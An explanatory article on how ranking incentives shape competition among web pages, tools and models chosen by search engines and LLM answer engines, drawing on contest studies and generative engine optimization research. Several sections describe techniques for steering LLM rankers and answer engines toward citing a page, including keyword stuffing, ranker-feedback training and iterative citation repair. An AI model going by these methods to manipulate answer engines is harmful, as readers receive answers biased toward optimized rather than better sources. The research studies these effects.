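# Competition between AI systems in retrieval and model marketplaces: how ranking incentives shape what information and models users receive

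## How AI systems, tools and sources come to be chosen by rank

A ranker is a system that orders competing suppliers or picks one of them. For two decades the familiar example was the search engine, which listed web pages in response to a query, and the pages near the top got most of the visits. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text that can answer questions and carry out tasks, now do much of this choosing. The LLM inside a chatbot selects the web pages it draws on for an answer and the outside services it uses to look up a price or book a table. An LLM that works through a task by calling such services is known as an agent. LLMs are also chosen and ranked themselves, as users pick among chatbots, software developers pick among models, and public leaderboards rank the models.

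The ranking incentive is the traffic or money a supplier gains from a higher rank. It can lead the supplier to improve what it offers, to improve only how the offer looks, or to cut quality where nobody checks. User welfare, the real value of what people receive, may therefore rise or fall.

*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a layered market in which users choose among the LLMs that write answers, and those LLMs choose among retrievers, the systems that fetch documents relevant to a query. Retrievers compete on quality, cost and the collections they control. A system's success therefore depends on its rivals as well as its own merits, as Kim and colleagues illustrate with a small simulated market of models.

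### One request, five choices

A person in San Francisco who asks a chatbot for a nearby restaurant has already chosen the chatbot, and the company behind it earns the subscription or advertising revenue. How concentrated the chatbot market is depends on the measure. The search-marketing firm Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of the 76 billion sessions on six chatbots in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Three months earlier, Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) had reported a much smaller share, although ChatGPT still had over a billion monthly users. The analytics firm Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's share at 46.4%, Google's Gemini at 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude at 10.3%, according to Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026). Those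 shares match user counts, in which someone who opens Gemini once a month counts as much as someone who uses ChatGPT all day.

When ChatGPT uses outside search providers, it typically rewrites a person's question into one or more queries, as OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains. If the person once mentioned being vegan, a question about restaurants may become "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". The search provider gains the query traffic and usually works from ChatGPT's wording rather than the person's.

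The pages then compete for rank. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT ranks results by "multiple factors" and that it doesn't guarantee any site a place. Higher-ranked documents tend to be the ones cited. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) used one LLM both to rank documents and to write answers from them, and a cited document outranked an uncited one about 85% of the time.

Google puts generated summaries called AI Overviews on many result pages, but people rarely click the sources cited in them. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults through March 2025. People clicked a search result on 15% of visits to pages without an overview and on 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1% of visits to pages with one. Searches that trigger an overview differ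 from other searches, so the comparison alone cannot prove that overviews reduce clicks, but the gap remained after adjustment for the length and wording of the query.

An early 2026 experiment by Agarwal and Sen gives stronger evidence that AI overviews reduce clicks on other results. They gave over 1,000 people a browser extension that removed the overviews for a random part of the group. When an overview appeared, it cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8%, and the loss came mainly from searches where the overview was at the top of the page. Links inside the overviews supplied about 8% of all clicks. Participants reported no measurable gain in search quality from the overviews. Position still matters a great deal, but the search engine's own answer now often takes the top position.

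If the person wants to book a table, the chatbot also needs a booking service. ChatGPT may show availability from OpenTable, Resy or Yelp, and that service gets the booking. Sellers of other tools compete for ChatGPT's calls largely through the descriptions they write. OpenAI's *Optimize Metadata* advises them to treat these descriptions "like product copy", and its *Plugin guidelines* say that tools that satisfy users may receive directory placement or proactive suggestions.

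The last choice is which computers run the model. OpenAI makes this choice for ChatGPT. Many other apps use open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, so several companies may sell access to the same model. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes each request to one of these hosts, used to weight each host by one divided by the square of its price, so a host charging $1 was nine times more likely to get the first try than a host charging $3. By November 2026 it was comparing hosts on effective price, speed, reliability, spare capacity and quality, and sending most of the traffic to those close to the best. It measures quality by whether the model's calls to tools are well formed, so a host could run a slightly worse version of the model without losing anything on that measure, as long as it formatted those calls correctly.

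### Productive, redistributive and deceptive effort

Suppose a restaurant owner wants to appear in more chatbot answers. She could hire a better cook, which is productive effort because the food improves. She could leave the food alone and rewrite the website around phrases that chatbots tend to search for. This is redistributive effort, because it changes only her rank, and the customers she gains are customers another restaurant loses. Or she could advertise a vegan kitchen that in fact cooks with butter, which is deceptive effort because the description is false.

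Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, warn against treating every response to a score as gaming. They borrow Daniel Koretz's list of the ways schools prepare pupils for tests. Teachers can work harder, work more effectively or teach more, as supporters of high-stakes tests hope, but they can also cheat. Coaching pupils in the quirks of one test format comes close to pure redistribution. The remaining two items, reallocation and alignment, are harder to classify, because moving class time toward the tested topics can teach pupils more of some things and less of others.

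Strategic edits to raise a web page's rank are also hard to tell from ordinary ones. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2025) points out that publishers edit pages for many reasons, such as keeping up with events, and that telling the two kinds of edit apart was difficult even when people wrote everything. An LLM that helps with the writing may improve the prose and the rank at once. The paper suggests looking for mechanisms that discourage strategic edits without penalizing ordinary updates.

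Gaming and quality can rise together. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators competing on a platform that rewards engagement. In the model, creators who use more tricks invest at least as much in quality as those who use fewer, because they have to offer enough substance to keep readers from leaving. A misleading headline is therefore poor evidence that the article is bad.

In some contests, competitors may gain rank mostly through real improvement. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) presents a model in which developers divide investment among capabilities, such as mathematics and coding, to win more head-to-head comparisons. In data from the leaderboard LM Arena, developers improved more in the categories where they lagged but kept distinct strengths. However, the model assumes that investment always goes into capability and never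 into faking it, so it cannot be used to estimate how much of a real leaderboard gain is genuine.

### Why rankers rely on stand-ins for quality

A ranker could reward quality if it could observe it directly, but often even the buyer cannot judge it. In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, such as restaurant meals, whose quality the buyer learns only after using them. With a third group, credence goods, the buyer may never learn the quality, because checking takes expertise or costs more than it is worth. A chatbot's answer can be an experience good or a credence good. Someone who asks for a train time learns at the station whether the answer was right, but someone who asks about a supplement's long-term effects may never know.

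Rankers score features that usually accompany quality, such as reviews or clear structure. This exposes them to Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart put forward in a 1975 article. In its common form, the law is that a measure becomes less accurate once people target it. When restaurants aren't trying to raise their review scores, a high score mostly reflects good cooking. Once rank depends on the score, some owners buy reviews, and the score becomes a less reliable sign of good cooking.

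Gao and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation covering six domains, including retail, books and news. In each round, an LLM ranked the documents for every query, and a statistical classifier picked the five features that best distinguished the top tenth. Another LLM then rewrote some of the remaining documents toward those features, with instructions to preserve the facts. A separate LLM judged quality. After 20 rounds, the correlation between how closely a document matched the winning features and its judged quality had fallen in all six domains. The drop averaged 0.068 and ranged from 0.018 for books to 0.107 for general web pages.

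These declines are small, and the correlation stayed positive throughout, but rewriting alone does not seem to explain them. When the LLM targeted randomly chosen features instead, the correlation barely changed for retail and rose slightly for debate. For news it fell by 0.036, compared with 0.104 when the LLM targeted the winning features. Gao and colleagues also found that judged quality did not fall steadily, and in retail it rose.

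A better scoring rule can encourage real improvement over gaming, within limits. Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine a review platform that ranks restaurants by ratings and number of visitors. An owner can pay for fake reviews or fake check-ins, or improve the food, which raises both measures. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an hour of cooking adds 1 point to each measure, while an hour spent on either kind of fakery adds 1.5 points to one. If the platform counts only ratings, an hour spent on fake reviews adds 1.5 points to the score and an hour of cooking adds 1. If it averages the two measures, cooking still adds 1 point but fakery adds only 0.75.

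If an hour of fakery instead adds 2.5 points, an owner who splits the hour between faking reviews and faking check-ins gains 1.25 points on both measures, and no weighting can give the honest cook a higher score. The core of Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem is that an evaluator can induce the effort it wants only if the supplier cannot redirect that effort to something else that scores better. When the supplier cannot do so, a weighted sum of the features is enough to induce the desired effort.

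### Two pages, one hundred visits

Suppliers may know that an effort is wasteful and make it anyway. Imagine two equally good web pages that share 100 visits. Rewriting a page to suit the ranker costs its owner the equivalent of 10 visits. If only one owner rewrites, that page gets 70 visits and the other gets 30. If both rewrite, they share the visits equally again. After the cost of rewriting, the owners are left with these payoffs:

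| | B's owner does not rewrite | B's owner rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| **A's owner does not rewrite** | A 50, B 50 | A 30, B 60 |
| **A's owner rewrites** | A 60, B 30 | A 40, B 40 |

If B's owner does not rewrite, A's owner gets 60 by rewriting and 50 by not rewriting. If B's owner does rewrite, A's owner gets 40 by rewriting and 30 by not rewriting. Rewriting is better for A's owner in both cases, and B's owner has the same payoffs. So both rewrite and get 40 each, although each would have gotten 50 if neither had rewritten.

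This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story of two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept quiet. The dilemma depends on how much effort rewriting takes. A lone rewriter gains 20 visits, so neither owner would rewrite if the effort were equivalent to losing 25 visits.

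The effect on the reader depends on how the owners used their effort. If they checked facts and filled gaps, both pages are better and the reader gains, even though the owners would have preferred an agreement not to compete. If they only rearranged headings and phrases, the reader finds the same information as before, and the owners have wasted work worth 20 visits. If they added false claims, both the reader and the owners lose. Rewording is harmless to the reader here only because the pages were equally good to begin with. Had one been better, rewording could have lifted the worse page above it and harmed the reader without any false claims.

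### Four questions for any ranked market

A ranking system that tests products can reward quality, but one that has only the sellers' descriptions rewards good descriptions. OpenRouter falls between the two because it measures speed and failures on live traffic but has only a narrow check on the answers themselves.

The risk of losing repeat customers disciplines a supplier only when users can trace a bad result back to it. A diner can judge a restaurant by the end of the meal and avoid it next time, but a chatbot user who acts on a bad answer may notice the harm late or never, and may not know whether the fault lay with the model, a cited page or the company that ran the computers.

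*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who face a pass mark and can either improve, which takes a known amount of effort, or manipulate their score, which takes less effort but may fail. The overall pattern of behavior depends on the relative effort and effectiveness of the two options. When improvement takes enough effort, everyone who acts at all manipulates. Moving the pass mark changes which people choose each option, but not the overall pattern. In every version of the model, people just short of the mark prefer to manipulate. A stricter ranker may therefore achieve less than one that makes manipulation harder or improvement easier.

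Finally, the loss may fall on suppliers, such as two owners who reword their pages to no effect or an honest rival whose visits drop from 50 to 30, or on users who trusted a false description. If users notice and leave, the ranker loses business too and has a reason to act. It has much less reason when the loss falls on outsiders, such as the publishers whose clicks fell under AI Overviews while people kept searching Google as often as before.

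## Authors competing for the top of a search result

Long before LLMs, web authors edited their pages to rank higher in search results, and this practice, called search engine optimization, became an industry. A research group at the Technion in Haifa studies the legitimate part of it, which the group calls competitive search. Authors see how their documents ranked for a query, edit them, see the new ranking and edit again. This is hard to observe on the web because pages change for many reasons and search companies keep their logs private, so the group ran its own contests.

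### Students competing for exam credit

In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) ran the first contest, with 52 students on a course about search technology. Each student wrote plain-text documents of up to 150 words for three of 31 queries, such as "used car parts" and "cheap internet". Five students competed for each query (six in one case) over eight rounds. From the second round on, they saw the previous round's documents in ranked order. They did not know how the ranker worked. It used LambdaMART, a machine-learning method, to combine 25 features, such as how often the query's words appeared and how varied the vocabulary was.

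First place earned two thirds of an exam point, and every other place earned one third. Many students barely edited under this scheme, so from the fifth round on, first place earned a full point and places below third earned nothing.

Only two students never won a round, and the most successful won 11 of a possible 24. Students who lost tended to imitate the winner. If their document had a smaller or larger share of the query's words than the winner's, that share tended to move toward the winner's. The same happened with features the students had no reason to think about, such as the proportion of common words like "the" and "of", because copying the winner's text also copied those features.

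The imitation was regular enough to make winners predictable. When a different author took first place, a classifier using only how each document had changed and how closely it resembled the previous winner correctly labeled 88% of documents as winners or losers. Labeling every document a loser would have been correct for 75%.

The share of documents that human judges found relevant to the query fell over the eight rounds, which Raifer and colleagues count as harm from optimization. The decline is hard to interpret because every student had received the same relevant example at the start, and from the second round the ranker rewarded documents for differing from it. Students responded by adding noise and irrelevant material. The trend in keyword stuffing, the unnatural repetition of search terms, is more suggestive of such harm. Stuffing mostly declined until the fifth round, then rose again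 after the prize for first place went up.

### Why losers copy winners

Raifer and colleagues also offer a model in which imitation is sensible. Each document has a position on a line from 0 to 1, which could represent its share of query words. The ranker's scores are highest at an ideal point on the line and fall steadily on either side, but authors do not know where that point is. An author gets 1 for first place and 0 otherwise, minus a tiny penalty that grows with the size of each edit.

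If the winner is at 0.6 and a loser is at 0.3, the loser knows that the ideal point is above 0.3, so moving down cannot help. The ideal point could be above or below 0.6, but moving past the winner is worse for the loser than moving toward it. The loser therefore moves slightly toward 0.6, and the winner does not move.

The model uses a minmax regret equilibrium rather than an ordinary Nash equilibrium because the authors cannot assign probabilities to where the ideal point lies. In this equilibrium, each author minimizes the most it could regret on learning the ranker's true preferences, given what the other authors do. The students behaved much as if LambdaMART had a single ideal point for each feature, although it does not.

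Because authors imitate the top-ranked document, it has great influence on what they write, whether or not it deserves its rank. *Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) describes later contests in which Gregory Goren and colleagues put a chosen document at the top by hand. Students shortened their documents when the chosen one was short, and shifted toward one aspect of the query when it covered that aspect. When it contained the query's words but was irrelevant, the number of relevant documents fell. A ranking mistake can thus harm readers both through the bad page at the top and through the pages that copy it.

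### Where ranking by relevance fails

Most search methods are based on the probability ranking principle (PRP), which Stephen Robertson set out in 1977. Under this principle, a search engine estimates the probability that each document is relevant to the query and lists the documents from most to least probable. If one document's relevance does not depend on another's, and users value the same things, no other order serves them better. However, that result assumes that the documents don't change. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) proved in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* that the principle may not give the best order when authors change their documents in response to the ranking.

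This example uses invented numbers but follows the logic of their model. Two authors run cycling sites. Of every 100 searches, 80 are about brakes and 20 are about gears. A page about one topic is worth 1 to a reader who wants that topic and 0 to anyone else, while a page that covers both is worth 0.8 to either reader. Readers open only the top result, and equally relevant pages split the searches. Each author earns the total value that readers get from opening their page.

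Under the PRP, a page about brakes alone beats a mixed page on every brake search. Now suppose the ranker instead puts the mixed page first on 40% of those searches:

| Pages the authors write | PRP: authors earn | PRP: readers get | With swaps: authors earn | With swaps: readers get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both write about brakes | 40 and 40 | 80 | 40 and 40 | 80 |
| One about brakes, one mixed | 80 and 16 | 96 | 48 and 41.6 | 89.6 |
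| Both mixed | 40 and 40 | 80 | 40 and 40 | 80 |

Under the PRP, the author of the mixed page earns 16 and could earn 40 by deleting the part about gears. A page about gears alone would earn at most 20. So both authors write about brakes, and the 20 people who search for gears find nothing. With the swaps, the mixed page earns 41.6, slightly more than the 40 its author would get by dropping gears, and the other author has no reason to change either. Some brake readers get a slightly worse page and lose 6.4 in total, but the gear readers gain 16.

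Ben Basat and colleagues compare ranking rules by their price of anarchy, which is the best total that cooperating authors could reach divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. The best total here is 100, reached when one page is about brakes and the other is about gears. As long as each author settles on one page, the price of anarchy is 1.25 under the PRP and about 1.12 with swaps.

The PRP is still the best rule by this measure when every page covers a single topic and all authors write equally well, as Kurland and Tennenholtz explain. The model assumes that the ranker knows each page's true relevance and that authors gain exactly when readers do. In practice, a ranker has to estimate relevance, and an author who learned about the swaps could add a token paragraph about gears to qualify for them.

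Another advantage of the PRP, at least in some models, is stability. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz) proves that if authors under the PRP keep making changes that benefit them, they eventually reach an equilibrium.

### One page, several queries

Stability can disappear when one page has to rank for several queries. *Competitive Retrieval* (Nachimovsky and Raiber, 2024) studies a model in which each author divides a page among the queries and the ranker has the same ideal share for each query. An author's payoff is the number of queries for which the page ranks first.

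With two authors, three queries and an ideal share of 60%, there is no equilibrium in which each author settles on one page. No page can give 60% of its space to more than one query. Whatever one author writes, the other can win two queries by giving slightly more space to the two that the first page covers least. They can't both win two of the three queries, so at least one always has a reason to edit. In general, with *n* authors, *m* queries and an ideal share *p*, such an equilibrium exists only if *p* is at most 1 / max(⌈2*m*/*n* − 1⌉, 1), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For two authors and three queries, the limit is 50%. If there are at least as many authors as queries, an equilibrium always exists, because authors can specialize.

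Even then, authors may never find it. Nachimovsky and Raiber give an example with an ideal share of exactly 50%:

1. The first author's page gives the three queries 30%, 40% and 0%, and the second's gives them 20%, 30% and 50%.
2. The second author switches to 40%, 50% and 10%, which wins all three.
3. The first replies with 50%, 30% and 20%, which wins two.
4. The second answers with 0%, 40% and 30%, which also wins two.

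The authors are now back where they began, except that they have traded places and the first and third queries have swapped. They can repeat this cycle forever, and readers see the top result change for no editorial reason.

Nachimovsky and Raiber ran contests with 84 students over ten rounds to see how people handle several queries at once. Each document competed for three wordings of the same question. Some contests used LambdaMART and others used BERT, a neural network that scores how well a text matches a query by its meaning as well as its words. Among documents that won at least one wording, 65% to 67% won all three under LambdaMART, compared with 7% to 9% under BERT.

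Moving up in the results for every wording of a question at once was much harder with the neural ranker, BERT, but that does not make BERT better for readers. It ordered the documents quite differently for different wordings, so two people who wanted the same thing could get different top results. One apparent benefit of competing for several wordings was that documents grew longer and more varied, whereas in the 2017 contest, where each document targeted one query, they had become more repetitive.

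### When LLMs write the documents

Students could use AI tools in half of these contests. Their documents were less similar to the previous round's documents than those of students without the tools, and judges found them slightly better written. The students still drew on earlier winners, and 24 of the 44 prompts they shared included a winning document from the previous round.

*LEMSS* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) simulates ranking contests in which LLMs replace human authors, and compares them with a contest among students that used the same ranker. The LLMs' documents converged more than the students' did, although outright copying was only a little more common. After seven rounds, an average of 3.8 of the four student documents were distinct, compared with 3.6 to 3.75 for the LLMs. Judges rated the LLMs' documents higher for quality but slightly lower for relevance.

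The choice of LLM to write the documents mattered more than the choice of ranker. When five copies of Google's Gemma 2 competed, only about half the documents were still distinct after 30 rounds. Telling another model, Llama 3.1, not to copy produced more distinct documents, but quality and relevance were lower in most rounds.

The students' AI-assisted work was probably more varied because they brought their own prompts and ideas. The LLM authors in each simulated contest were copies of one model with the same type of prompt, and differed only in an assigned persona, such as an English teacher or a professional editor. How much the web converges may therefore depend on how many publishers use the same model with similar instructions.

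Publishers can also train a model to write documents that rank highly. *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning from ranker feedback. It paired documents that the ranker had put first with ones it had put last, and trained an LLM to produce text more like the top-ranked one. In one version, the pairs came from five independent rewrites of the same document, and in the other, from simulated contests in which five copies of a model kept responding to one another.

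The second version worked much better. A small Mistral model, the weakest of four before training, won 60% of rounds against four untrained rivals built on various models, compared with 20% expected by chance. When its training data came from independent rewrites, it won only 29%. Most of the advantage therefore came from learning how rivals respond, and a small part from learning what ranks well. The gain varied a lot by model, and a trained Llama did no better than its best untrained rival.

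Some of the skill carried over to other rankers. A Mistral agent trained on the ranker Contriever won 44% to 58% of rounds under three others, but one trained on E5 won only 27% to 29% under other rankers. A publisher that finds a good enough substitute to practice on may therefore not need access to the search engine it wants to rank highly in.

The trained agent also stayed closer to its original document than the untrained ones in most rounds, but the standard was loose. In the first four rounds, the documents scored above 0.5 on a measure of how many sentences followed from the original, and a document could score that high with nearly half its sentences unsupported.

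### LLM rankers and LLM-written text

An LLM can be the ranker as well as the author. Nachimovsky and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, led by Sunhao Dai, which found that neural rankers favor LLM-written text over human-written text. In their own tests, they measured how far an edited document climbed as a fraction of the farthest it could have moved. The table gives the averages for two LLM rankers and for BM25, an older formula based on counting the query's words:

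| Who edited the document | Gemma ranks | Llama ranks | BM25 ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.117 | 0.078 | 0.071 |
| Gemma | 0.497 | 0.280 | 0.217 |
| Llama | 0.354 | 0.640 | 0.084 |

Each LLM's edited documents rose the most when that LLM ranked them. Llama's edits beat Gemma's only when Llama was the ranker, which suggests that Llama didn't simply write better documents. The students' row is less informative because the students had been editing in response to a different ranker, while the researchers tuned the LLM authors' settings to each ranker in the table.

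Such a preference would reward publishers for finding out which model a search engine uses and writing with it. It could also lower the ranking of human-written pages that are at least as good. But the evidence comes from small models released in 2024, with fewer than ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It cannot show whether the much larger models of 2025 and 2026 have the same preference, or how strong it is.

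Constant editing also helped authors less than one would expect from the rising scores once everyone did it. Nachimovsky and colleagues ran simulated contests in which four automated authors kept editing their documents and a fifth never changed its own. The unedited document's average position was between 2.8 and 3.5 out of five, depending on the ranker and on who wrote the queries. The middle position is 3, so the unedited document ranked at most half a position below the middle on average.

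### From the classroom to the open web

Imitation is the contest finding most likely to hold on the real web. Kurland and Tennenholtz report that, as in the contests, highly ranked pages for the same query grew more alike over time in historical snapshots of ClueWeb09, a large research collection of web pages. However, the pages may have converged for reasons unrelated to rank.

The size of the effects is much less certain. A student needed only time to replace all 150 words of a document, while a shop that sells car parts has to keep describing the parts it sells. The students had four or five rivals, all visible, and the ranker used only text. Web search engines also use links and other signals, change their formulas and remove spam, and a publisher cannot tell which of these moved its page. The same cycle of ranking and rewriting now extends to answer engines, where publishers compete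 for citations instead of positions in a list.

The contests also leave the failure of the PRP largely untested. Each one fixed the topic in advance, so it could show documents on that topic becoming more alike but not whole topics going uncovered. The open web has a protection against uncovered topics that the two-author example lacks, because new authors can join. If four cycling sites already shared the 80 brake searches, a fifth would get 16 searches by writing about brakes and 20 by writing about gears. Rare topics would stay uncovered much longer. With 99 searches for brakes and only one for gears, gears would not become the better choice until the hundredth author joined.

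## Web pages rewritten to be cited in AI answers

An answer engine retrieves web pages and writes one answer from them, usually with citations. ChatGPT's web search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews all work this way. Publishers who once edited pages to rank higher in a list of links now also edit them to be cited in these answers, a practice known as generative engine optimization (GEO).

GEO is already a business. *GEOHunter* (2026) examines a network that places articles for clients, often under list-style headlines. In a pilot test, AI assistants named the client in 44% of answers to buyers' questions and a comparison brand, usually a category leader, in 53%. The comparison does not measure how often the assistants would have named the clients without the articles.

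### From a question to a citation

A page has to get through several stages before an engine cites it, as Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, explains in a survey of 45 studies:

1. The engine either searches the web or answers from what its model learned in training. In one study of Swiss queries, ChatGPT did not search in 57.8% of runs.
2. If it searches, it retrieves candidate pages.
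3. It orders the candidates and passes text from the top ones to the LLM.
4. The LLM writes the answer and cites some of the pages it received.

The probability of a citation is therefore a product:

P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved, given a search) × P(cited, given retrieval)

A rewrite can raise a page's retrieval rate while lowering its citation rate once retrieved, or the reverse. Suppose an engine searches on 50 of every 100 questions, retrieves a page in 40% of those searches and cites it in 60% of those retrievals. The page gets 12 citations per 100 questions. If a rewrite raises the citation rate to 70% but lowers the retrieval rate to 30%, the page gets 10.5.

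Such losses occurred in a 2026 test that Martinez describes, SAGEO Arena, which used 171,003 documents. Rewriting only the body text cut pages' appearances in the top 20 by about 9%, their appearances in the top 10 after a second round of ranking by 16%, and their citations by 6%. Citations fell by less than appearances in the top 10, so the LLM was probably more likely than before to cite the pages that reached the top 10.

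Poor presentation explains few of the cases in which an AI engine retrieves a page but doesn't cite it. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 949 pairs of pages retrieved for the same question, where the engine cited only one page in each pair. In 23.6% of pairs, the engine could not get usable text from the uncited page, for instance because the content loaded through a script. In 65.5%, the uncited page lacked the information needed to answer the question, as when a page about British tax deadlines was retrieved for a question about American ones. Poor presentation explained only 5.4%, and the other 5.5% had causes outside the page, such as the engine's preference for Wikipedia. However, Tian and colleagues assigned each page to the first stage at which it failed, so a page that was both off-topic and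 badly written counted only as off-topic.

Relevance also matters on commercial engines. In *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), pages whose best paragraph closely matched the question got more citations on every engine. GEO guides recommend adding FAQ sections and markup that labels a page's contents for machines, but neither made a difference on any engine. Pages whose titles matched the question got more citations from Gemini and Perplexity but not from ChatGPT, which rewrites the question into its own searches.

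### Quotations and statistics, from 2024 to 2026

Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues named GEO in a 2024 paper. As Martinez recounts, they gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for a query, edited one of the pages and measured the share of the answer that the model attributed to it, giving more weight to words near the start. The share averaged 19.3% for an unedited page and 27.2% for a page with added quotations.

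That relative gain of about 41% is the source of the claim that GEO raises visibility by "up to 40%". The experiment could not show whether an engine would find the page, because the model always received it. Aggarwal and colleagues also did not strictly require the added statistics and references to be true.

Two teams tried the same kinds of edit on newer models in 2026. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, used Aggarwal's collection of queries and the same type of measure. Tian and colleagues used 204 other pages, with 40 test questions for each, and measured how often the engine cited the page at all. The table shows Aggarwal's results under GPT-3.5, Sourirajan's under gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3, and Tian's under GPT-4.1-mini:

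| Edit | GPT-3.5: share of answer | gpt-oss-120b: share of answer | Llama 3.3: share of answer | GPT-4.1-mini: citation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 20.0% | 20.2% | 56.6% |
| Add quotations | 27.2% | 22.0% | 22.6% | 59.0% |
| Add statistics | 25.2% | 23.1% | 22.4% | 60.5% |
| Cite sources | 24.6% | 21.7% | 21.4% | 60.5% |
| Improve fluency | 24.7% | 21.9% | 21.4% | 60.6% |
| Stuff with keywords | 17.7% | 20.5% | 21.7% | 62.4% |

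The relative gain from quotations shrank from 41% to 10–12% in Sourirajan's tests. Southern (2026) brought Tian's results to the trade press in December with *Adding Stats & Quotes Barely Moved AI Citations, Study Finds*. The old advice worked even less well when Tian and colleagues had the engine choose its supporting passages before writing the answer. Pages with added statistics, quotations or sources then did slightly worse than unedited pages.

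Keyword stuffing went from harmful to the most effective edit in the table's last column. Forrester (2026), a consultant who sells GEO services, warns publishers in *The Top GEO Tactics From 2024 Stopped Working* not to copy it, because a laboratory engine has no spam filter. Forrester also argues that changes to style and tone stopped working on a newer model, while repairs to a page's content and structure still worked. That claim is too sweeping, since rewriting pages to be easier to understand raised the citation rate from 56.6% to 71.1% in Tian's main test.

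Targeted repairs did better still, at 79.5%. Tian and colleagues built an AI system that compares an uncited page with a cited rival, diagnoses why the engine didn't cite it, edits a copy and queries the engine again. The system repeats this until the engine cites the page or the attempts run out. It then merges the edits that worked for 20 practice questions, and the researchers test the result on the other 40.

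The system uses the same engine for practice and evaluation, so tests in other settings give a better idea of the likely gain. With ChatGPT's web search, the citation rate rose from 39% to 48%, although the researchers had to tell ChatGPT to fetch the pages. The test had only 160 questions, so chance could account for part of the increase. No edit could get some pages cited. In one test case, the repair system expanded a university's page about a machine-learning course, but the engine still cited Coursera when asked for the best online courses.

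Statistics may help more with retrieval than with citation. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) found that pages with statistics had 2.11 times the odds of being retrieved in ChatGPT's web search, but only 1.17 times the odds of being cited. Tian's main test could not detect a retrieval benefit because the engine always received the page. But the ChatGPT figures compare pages that already differed, and those with statistics may also be better researched, so adding a number to a weak page may not have the same effect.

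### When rivals make the same edits

Shares of an answer always add up to 100%, so a page can gain share only if other pages lose it. If every page makes the same edit equally well, none of them gains, as with the two pages that shared 100 visits.

Haritz Puerto and colleagues' *C-SEO Bench* (2025) tested methods of rewriting web pages to be cited in AI answers. It covers product recommendations and question answering in six domains, with about 1,900 queries and 16,360 documents. According to Martinez, only three of 54 combinations of method and domain produced a significant gain, and none of the three was in question answering. Gains shrank as more page authors adopted a method. Moving a document nearer the top of the text given to the LLM had a larger effect than most rewrites.

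The effect of GEO also depends on a page's starting rank. In Aggarwal's experiment, citing sources raised the fifth-ranked page's share by 115% and cut the first-ranked page's share by 30%. GEO may therefore help small sites at the expense of established ones, which is good for readers only if the small sites deserved more attention.

Sourirajan and colleagues trained a model to read the rival pages before choosing which edits to combine. With gpt-oss-120b, pages edited by the model reached a 32.6% share when rivals did not optimize. Their share fell more slowly than that of pages edited by other methods as GEO spread to up to 80% of the documents. But the rivals used random combinations of edits, quotations alone or an older automated method, never the new model, so the test cannot show how much of its advantage would remain if it were widely adopted.

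### Twenty rounds of rewriting

The CHASE simulation by Gao and colleagues, which provided the earlier evidence on Goodhart's law, shows what repeated rewriting can do to a whole collection of documents. It started from *C-SEO Bench* documents, with 20 queries in each of six domains and five to ten documents per query. Each round followed the steps outlined earlier, with these details:

1. **Rank.** Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents for each query five times, in shuffled order, and the simulation averaged the ranks.
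2. **Find the winners' features.** Software measured 25 features of each document, such as its length and its density of headings or quotations. The top tenth's averages on the five most distinctive features became the targets.
3. **Rewrite.** Each of the other documents had an average chance of 29% of being selected. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rewrote the selected ones toward the targets. The simulation rejected any rewrite that changed the length by more than half.
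4. **Evaluate.** At the start and after every fifth round, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the documents from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

Gao and colleagues then calculated Spearman's correlation between a document's closeness to the winning profile and its judged quality. This measure compares two orderings: 1 means they are identical, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The table gives the values before the first rewrite and after round 20:

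| Domain | Correlation | Change in correlation | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | −0.047 | 3.51 → 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 → 0.062 | −0.067 | 2.27 → 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 → 0.004 | −0.018 | 3.02 → 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 → 0.095 | −0.107 | 2.91 → 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | −0.104 | 2.20 → 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | −0.065 | 3.03 → 3.03 |

The correlation fell in every domain, but average quality across the domains fell by only about 0.03 points on the five-point scale. Books had the smallest fall in correlation and the largest fall in quality, so a weaker signal and worse documents are separate problems.

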